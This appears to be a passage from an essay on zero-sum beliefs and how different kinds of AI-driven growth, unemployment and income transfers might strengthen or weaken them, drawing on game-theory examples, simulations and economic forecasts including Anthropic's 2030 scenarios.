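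People whose home villages had more rain during their first 20 years thought in less zero-sum terms. Rain improves harvests, so this finding agrees with the international evidence on growth in early life. It is also less open to the objection that beliefs caused the growth, because beliefs don't affect rainfall.

### What a zero-sum habit costs

People have less reason to abandon a way of thinking that serves them reasonably well. In *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) assume that zero-sum thinkers follow the maximin rule, choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. The rule makes sense against an opponent who gains whatever you lose, and Hargreaves Heap and Seven ask how it performs when both sides can gain.

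In one of their examples, two players each choose X, Y or Z. The table shows what a player receives, and the game is the same for both.

| Player's choice | Other chooses X | Other chooses Y | Other chooses Z | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Y | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Z | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

A maximin player chooses Z. Standard game theory predicts that both players will choose Y, because this is the only pair of choices from which neither would want to switch alone (a Nash equilibrium). Yet two maximin players get 6 each, while two equilibrium players get 5 each. When the two types meet, the maximin player gets 4 and the equilibrium player gets 3. Even an opponent who foresaw Z and chose the best reply, X, would get 7 while the maximin player got 8.

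This doesn't make maximin a good rule in general. When each player has only two choices, two maximin players can't both do better than they would in every equilibrium. Across all symmetric games of the kind in the table, neither rule does better overall. Hargreaves Heap and Seven conclude that zero-sum thinking carries no general disadvantage that would make it die out, and that it may be harder to dislodge than people suppose.

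The argument depends on whether zero-sum thinkers use a maximin rule, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. No survey has established that they do. If they do, they may not notice when the rule hurts them. Suppose two neighbours can each earn $4,000 by working alone or $10,000 by investing in a joint business, but if only one invests, that person earns nothing. A maximin player always works alone, so she never finds out whether her neighbour would have invested.

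*Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms*, by Mengesha, Sun and Roy (2026), suggests that the fear of such losses can hold back a whole society. In their simulations, people differ in their attitudes to risk and in how precisely they calculate, and they can change the kind of game they play. Populations that didn't mind risk settled on games in which both sides gained by coordinating. Risk aversion shifted them toward games in which people protected themselves by refusing to cooperate. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, shifted them back to coordination.

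Cooperation was highest when people calculated moderately well, while very precise calculation combined with strong risk aversion could trap a population in zero-sum norms. Mengesha and colleagues expect persuasion to fail as long as the risks remain, because the first people to cooperate would be exploited by the rest and give up. They expect insurance and safety nets to work better because these make trusting others less risky.

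If they are right, an AI boom that made jobs less secure could preserve zero-sum norms even as incomes rose. But the simulations used only 200 artificial people at a time, and the way the researchers scaled payoffs affected the results more than any of the biases did. Their finding about loss aversion also seems to conflict with Gavrilets and Seabright's suggestion that loss aversion makes zero-sum messages more persuasive. The American experiment that paid people $1,000 a month could have tested the idea about safety nets, but it didn't measure zero-sum beliefs.

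### How long it takes for a new generation to grow up

If growth affects beliefs only through childhood, simple arithmetic limits how fast they can change. Suppose, as a hypothetical example that comes from none of these studies, that growth jumps from 2 to 15 percent a year in 2027 and stays there. For someone aged a in 2027, where a is 20 or less,

formative-years growth = [2 × a + 15 × (20 − a)] / 20

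Five years after fast growth begins, someone who was 15 at the start would have lived through 15 years of slow growth and five of fast growth, for an average of 5.25 percent. The last column applies the international estimate of −0.372 to each age group.

| Age in 2027 | Formative-years growth | Turns 20 in | Change in zero-sum beliefs (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 | 2% | Already has | 0 |
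| 15 | 5.25% | 2032 | −0.012 |
| 10 | 8.5% | 2037 | −0.024 |
| 5 | 11.75% | 2042 | −0.036 |
| Newborn | 15% | 2047 | −0.048 |

The first people to grow up entirely in the boom would turn 20 in 2047. If there were equal numbers of adults at every age from 20 to 79, only a third of them would have spent any of their childhood in the boom by then, and the average adult's score would have fallen by 0.008. It would take until about 2107 for everyone under 80 to have grown up in the boom.

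The dates are more reliable than the figures in the last column, which apply the estimate to growth rates far above those in the data. But even the dates depend on the assumption that growth stops affecting people's beliefs at age 20, and Chinoy and colleagues leave open whether it does.

### Quick changes in adults

The surveys in Kananga suggest that adults may change their minds much faster. The average zero-sum score there fell from 0.372 in 2015 to 0.158 in 2019, a drop of more than one standard deviation. Between those years, a conflict killed an estimated 5,000 people in the region and brought in a large amount of foreign aid. Bergeron and colleagues think residents may have seen the aid as increasing the total resources available, since one family could benefit without taking from another.

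The fall is about eleven times the difference that the international estimate predicts between people who grew up with 2 percent growth and people who grew up with 7 percent, although the two scales aren't strictly comparable. The fall is far from proof that aid changed beliefs, because the researchers interviewed different people in the two years and had no similar city without aid for comparison. The war could also have affected the answers.

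Their laboratory experiment is better evidence that people respond quickly to their situation. In one version, groups of seven or eight people took a French test, and only the best two won large prizes. In the other, they drew marbles and put them back, so any number could win. Each participant could then pay 100 Congolese francs to take 500 away from another player. Participants did this to winners 44 percent of the time after the test and 22 percent after the draw. Part of the difference may come from resentment of people who do well in exams, which the researchers could only partly control for. The experiment also measured spite rather than belief.

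American employees likewise gave more zero-sum answers within minutes of reading about a downturn. But Andrews Fearon and Friedrich Götz, whom Gavrilets and Seabright quote, regard the zero-sum mindset as a fairly stable trait that brief experiments are unlikely to change. Both could be true if people have a general outlook that changes slowly but also react to immediate threats and opportunities.

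Because beliefs change at these two speeds, political thinking could be more zero-sum early in an AI boom than later. A woman who lost her job to AI in 2028 might give more zero-sum survey answers within months. A child born that year might grow up to think in less zero-sum terms, but couldn't vote until 2046.

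## What different kinds of AI growth would do to zero-sum beliefs

How much zero-sum beliefs strengthen or weaken will depend on the kind of growth AI brings. Published forecasts for the US economy range from slightly faster growth than usual to unprecedented growth, and they differ on how many people would keep their jobs.

### The US economy in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, almost twice the rate of the previous quarter, as Brown reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). One fast quarter doesn't establish a trend, and growth was only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025. An economist quoted in Kansas Press Association's *US economy heats up on AI investment, consumer spending* (2026) expects AI investment to slow in 2027.

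Workers have seen little of this growth in their pay. Hourly wages rose by 3 percent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 percent, so an hour's work bought about 0.7 percent less (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent, but this was because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million in a year.

The labour share is also unusually low. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), workers' pay and benefits will probably come to less than half of US income in 2026, for the first time since at least 1929. Another official measure, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, is higher but also at a record low.

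It is hard to say how much of this is due to AI, because the national accounts have no separate line for it. Brown credits the upward revision in growth to AI data centers, software and consumer spending. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at a 37.4 percent rate, but that imports of chips and other AI goods surged too. If a company spends $100 on servers and $70 of that goes to imported parts, only $30 counts toward US output. Most long-run forecasts are also about workers becoming more productive, not about building data centers. In the second quarter, output rose 1.7 percent and hours rose 0.3 percent, so output per hour rose about 1.4 percent.

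Economists disagree about AI's role in the falling labour share. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate the AI boom, while Scheid (2026) says AI adoption played a part. The timing of the decline supports Daco's view. The labour share averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s and 55.5 percent since the start of 2020, so most of the decline came before companies could adopt generative AI.

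### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modelled three possible paths for the US economy in a working paper for Anthropic's research institute. They split workers into cognitive occupations (managers, professionals, sales and office staff, about 62 percent of the total) and everyone else, and assumed that AI affects only cognitive work before 2030. The reach of AI in each scenario comes from multiplying two assumptions:

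share of tasks affected = share AI could do or help with × how often people use it for them

In the extreme scenario, AI can do half of the economy's tasks and people use it for 60 percent of those, so it affects 30 percent of all tasks. It affects 12 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the modest one. The researchers also assumed that AI does more of these tasks without a human in the more dramatic scenarios.

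| In January 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the previous 12 months | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
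| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

The growth rates are for a single year, not a lasting trend, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. The labour shares start from a conventional figure of 60 percent, so they aren't comparable with the official figures above. The researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how people will use it. When they fed the answers into the model, the typical result was close to the substantial scenario.

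In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and the owners of capital receive the entire gain. Workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway, but cognitive workers lose 31 percent of their combined pay and other workers gain nearly the same amount. A laid-off paralegal would be right to say that electricians and shareholders were getting richer while people like her got poorer.

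The country could afford to compensate cognitive workers for their lost income. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, would bring these workers' income back to where it would have been. By the same arithmetic, giving them the same percentage gain as the whole economy would take about 18 percent of GDP.

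Less productive AI could make the conflict worse. One variation combined the substantial scenario's technology with the extreme scenario's displacement, and assumed that the economy was slow to add capital. GDP was only 7.2 percent higher than without AI, and protecting cognitive workers' income would have used up 84 percent of the gain. That is close to zero-sum, because compensating the losers would leave little for everyone else.

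### Why most economists expect slower growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. The median forecast in every group was 2.5 percent annual growth. Respondents also considered a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and robots can help in any home or factory.

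Even in that case, the economists' median forecast was growth of 3.5 percent by 2050. They expected 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work by then, compared with about 62 percent now. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that they expected unemployment of 6 percent in both 2030 and 2050. A summary of the survey, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance and the "moderate" one a 47 percent chance.

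The AI in this rapid scenario is far more capable than the AI in Anthropic's extreme scenario, which leaves out advances in robotics. Yet the economists expected less than a quarter as much growth. One reason is that the survey described what AI could do and left respondents to judge how soon people would use it, whereas Korinek and colleagues set their own figures for adoption. Someone who thinks hospitals and law firms will take decades to reorganise can expect ordinary growth even if AI becomes highly capable.

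Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not of how soon it would arrive. In the extreme scenario of Anthropic's model, the same AI could lower or raise average wages, depending on how easily the economy can add machines and computing power. If the economy is slow to add them, GDP is 21 percent higher than without AI and average wages are 9 percent lower. If it can add them without any rise in their cost, GDP is 43 percent higher and average wages 30 percent higher.

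Cambridge economist Diane Coyle argues in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that most studies look at how much AI could produce but not at what people will want. When a technology makes something very cheap, spending tends to move elsewhere. Almost everything in the UK economy depends on electricity, but generating it makes up only about 2 percent of that economy. If cognitive work became as cheap as lighting, its share of the economy could shrink in the same way, and growth would depend on things AI can't easily provide.

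Politics could also slow growth. AEI's *The End of Work?* (2026) quotes the economist Ben Jones, who doubts that an economy could keep growing by 30 percent a year. He thinks such growth would make existing machines and skills worthless so quickly that their owners would try to block it. Korinek and colleagues leave politics out of their model. If Jones is right, the growth rate both causes political conflict and partly depends on it.

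### A rough calculation of the effect on beliefs

None of these forecasters estimated what would happen to zero-sum beliefs. The calculation below is original and comes from no published study. It assumes that each of Anthropic's growth rates lasts for the first 20 years of someone's life, and it applies the international estimate of −0.372 from Chinoy and colleagues. Compared with someone who grew up with 2.4 percent growth, the expected differences are

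5.4 percent growth: −0.372 × 0.030 = −0.011

15.4 percent growth: −0.372 × 0.130 = −0.048

Even the larger figure is less than half a step on the ten-point survey scale, although 20 years of such growth would make the economy about 20 times bigger. Statistical error alone means the larger figure could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.07.

A boom that kept a child from rising one or two steps she otherwise would have could leave her about as zero-sum as if the boom had never happened. In the American survey, the zero-sum index was 0.022 lower for each step people had risen above their parents, or 0.044 lower among people with the same relative income today.

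Unemployment could have a similar effect sooner. The table also includes Sirola and Pitesa's estimate that each extra percentage point of unemployment raises zero-sum answers by about 0.006. It compares Anthropic's larger scenarios with the modest one, and the economists' rapid case with the US economy in 2025.

| Scenario | Extra growth | Effect of growing up with it | Extra unemployment | Effect at the time |
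|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 3.0 points | −0.011 | 0.7 points | +0.004 |
| Extreme | 13.0 points | −0.048 | 8.0 points | +0.044 |
| Economists' rapid case | 1.1 points | −0.004 | 2.0 points | +0.011 |

In the economists' rapid scenario, unemployment has more than twice as large an effect on zero-sum beliefs as growth does. In the extreme scenario, the two effects nearly cancel. But adults would feel the unemployment within months, while no one would have lived through a full 20 years of fast growth until about 2050.

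These figures give only a sense of scale. The growth and unemployment estimates use the WVS question, while the mobility estimate uses the four-question index, and the two measures are only weakly related. All three estimates are correlations, and researchers have challenged the one on unemployment. Growth of 15.4 percent is about three times the fastest rate in the data. The relationship might flatten well below that rate, since a child may not notice the difference between tenfold and twentyfold growth.

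The calculation also does not account for who receives the growth. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is only 0.5 percent higher than it would have been without AI. If children's beliefs depend on growth in their parents' pay rather than in GDP, most of the predicted fall of 0.048 would disappear.

### Four ways growth could reach people

Whether AI growth weakens or strengthens zero-sum beliefs therefore depends heavily on whether people keep their jobs and, if they don't, how they receive income. The table compares each of four cases with an economy that grows by about 2 percent a year without AI. In each cell, the first forecast covers five years and the second about 25. The confidence ratings are judgements of how likely the forecast direction of change is to be right. "Moderate" means about 70 percent, and "low" means only a little over 50 percent.

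| Case | General zero-sum belief | Demand for redistribution | Anti-pluralist attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad growth with jobs | Little change (moderate); slight fall (moderate) | Little change (moderate); little change (low) | Little change (moderate); slight fall (low) |
| Fast growth, displaced workers, weak transfers | Rise (moderate); still higher than without AI (low) | Rise (moderate); still higher than without AI (moderate) | Rise (low); still higher than without AI (low) |
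| Fast growth, transfers set each year | Little change (low); slight rise (low) | Rise (moderate); still higher than without AI (moderate) | Slight rise (low); slight rise (low) |
| Fast growth, widely owned capital | Little change (low); slight fall (low) | Little change (low); slight fall (low) | Little change (low); little change (low) |

Almost all the forecasts about anti-pluralist attitudes are low-confidence, because the evidence linking these attitudes to zero-sum thinking comes mostly from correlations in small surveys. The United States in late 2026 doesn't fit any of the four cases well. Most people who want jobs have them, as in the first case, but their pay is falling behind prices. Korinek and colleagues expect their scenarios to differ little before 2028, so the next year's economic data may not show which case is coming.

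### Broad growth with jobs

If AI mostly helps people do their work and pay rises in most occupations, growth might reach 5 percent, a little above the 4.7 percent peak of the dot-com boom in 1999. Friedman expected this kind of growth to make people more tolerant, and it is the kind most likely to reduce zero-sum thinking.

But the change would be slow and small. Unemployment is already about 4 percent, so it can't fall far enough to make adults noticeably less zero-sum. The main effect would come from children who grow up during the boom and score perhaps 0.01 lower on zero-sum beliefs as adults. Given the link between zero-sum beliefs and policy views in the American survey, that would reduce their support for redistribution by about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, which no ordinary poll could detect.

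Competition for housing might undo some of the benefit. Rainey reports that data center construction crowded out home building in the third quarter of 2026, when investment in housing fell at a rate of 3.3 percent. A young couple whose pay is rising but who keep being outbid on homes may not feel that there is enough for everyone.

Comparing 20-year-olds in 2046 with those of 2026 would test this forecast better than tracking the national average. Younger Americans are more zero-sum than older ones, so the average could rise as older people die, even if AI had no effect. If pay for the poorer half had risen quickly throughout the 2046 group's childhood and that group was still just as zero-sum, growth would probably matter less than the international estimate suggests.

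### Fast growth with displaced workers and weak transfers

Anthropic's extreme scenario without the 9 percent transfer would belong here. Unemployment would rise by about eight percentage points, and Andrew Hall thinks a rise of about two points would set off a populist backlash if people blamed AI. The economists' rapid case would barely reach that threshold, and the substantial scenario would fall well short of it.

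General zero-sum belief would probably rise within five years, because people tend to give more zero-sum answers when jobs are scarce. But wages for electricians, cooks and care workers would be a third higher than without AI, so these workers might become more optimistic about growth while office workers became less so, a split that the national average could hide. In Free Systems, Hall describes the common view that AI will mainly displace educated people in big cities, who are disproportionately Democrats. He isn't sure this is right, because complex office jobs combine many tasks and may be harder to automate than simpler work.

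Demand for redistribution would probably rise more than zero-sum belief. A manager who has lost her salary has a reason to want income support whatever she thinks about how people get rich. Karger and colleagues found that the general public already favoured a job guarantee, a universal basic income and retraining, while only 13.7 percent of economists supported the guarantee and 37.4 percent the basic income. But voters hurt by trade and robots often turned to politicians who promised protection, so some people hurt by AI could demand bans on automation or tighter immigration rules instead of higher taxes.

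The forecast for a full generation is much less certain because this case might not last that long. Displaced voters could win larger transfers or slow the boom, as Jones expects. Wages could also recover, as they did in Britain after 1840. If none of this happened, children would grow up in a booming economy while their families had few ways to get ahead, and their experience would give them little reason to think that one person's success helps others.

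If displaced workers' answers became more zero-sum about income classes but not about trade or ethnic groups, the forecast for general zero-sum belief should become "little change," but the forecast for redistribution should stay the same.

### Fast growth with transfers set each year

In this scenario, the government compensates displaced workers, but the legislature decides the amount every year. The payments would prevent much of the hardship that makes people think in more zero-sum terms. In the American cash experiment, three years of monthly payments had no significant effect on policy views or trust in institutions, so a large change in zero-sum beliefs within five years seems unlikely.

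Voters would demand more redistribution than they would without AI, because the size of the payment would matter so much to so many of them. Protecting cognitive workers' old income and giving them a full share of the gain are both reasonable goals, but in the extreme scenario the second costs twice as much. Parties could argue over the difference at every election. AEI's essay describes a future in which people without work hope a government shutdown won't delay their basic-income payment, which fairly illustrates how exposed they would be.

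This exposure might also increase anti-pluralist attitudes. A voter whose rent depends on which party wins has more reason to care about winning than about fair rules. Someone who expects new arrivals to reduce her payment has a reason to keep them out, even if she doesn't generally believe that people gain at others' expense. Children who grow up with such conflicts might learn that politics means taking money from other groups.

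Social Security is a good reason to doubt that living on government payments necessarily makes people think in zero-sum terms. Millions of older Americans already live mainly on such payments, yet older Americans are less zero-sum than younger ones. But retirees spent decades working and paying into the system, and a standing formula sets their benefits, so Congress doesn't have to vote on them each year. A 30-year-old who had never found a job would have neither a record of contributions nor benefits set by a standing formula.

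How the first few governments handled the payments would therefore be informative. If payments survived two changes of party without large cuts, people might come to treat them like Social Security, and the slight rises in the forecast would become less likely. If a new government cut payments mainly in places that had voted against it, zero-sum beliefs and anti-pluralist attitudes could both rise much more.

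### Fast growth with widely owned capital

Zero-sum belief might fall slightly if most households owned a substantial part of the AI economy, because they would gain from its growth without a new vote each year. Squatters in Buenos Aires who received legal titles to their land came to trust others more, and Israelis who held financial assets became more open to peace talks. Neither experiment measured zero-sum belief, so confidence in this prediction is low.

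Current forecasts suggest this case is unlikely. In the survey's rapid scenario, economists expected the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80 percent of wealth by 2050, up from 71 percent in 2025. If capital received 55 percent of national income, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, and households earned capital income in proportion to their wealth, the other nine-tenths would receive only 11 percent of national income from capital. If the richest tenth held half of all wealth instead, the rest would receive about 27 percent, which could replace a large part of many people's wages.

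Owners might want less redistribution, because taxes on capital would reduce their income. Swedish lottery winners became more opposed to such taxes, and new investors in England moved to the right on economic questions. The effect might be weaker if everyone held a small equal stake while a few founders kept enormous ones. For example, a citizen who received $10,000 a year from her shares could reasonably support a tax that cost her $100 and a founder $100 million.

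Anti-pluralist attitudes would probably change little. A hostile government would find it harder to take away private shares than to cut a yearly payment, so losing an election would be less frightening. But people who had lost their work could still resent having less influence than the founders, and immigrants who arrived without shares would have no secure place in the economy.

A government could test this case before relying on it. It could give randomly chosen adults enough AI shares to pay each of them several thousand dollars a year, let only half of them trade their shares, and ask both groups the four index questions over several years. If only the people who could trade became less zero-sum, universal ownership with a ban on selling would probably do little to change beliefs, although it would still protect people's income. If both groups did, that would be good reason to expect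 wide ownership to reduce zero-sum thinking even in an economy with few jobs.
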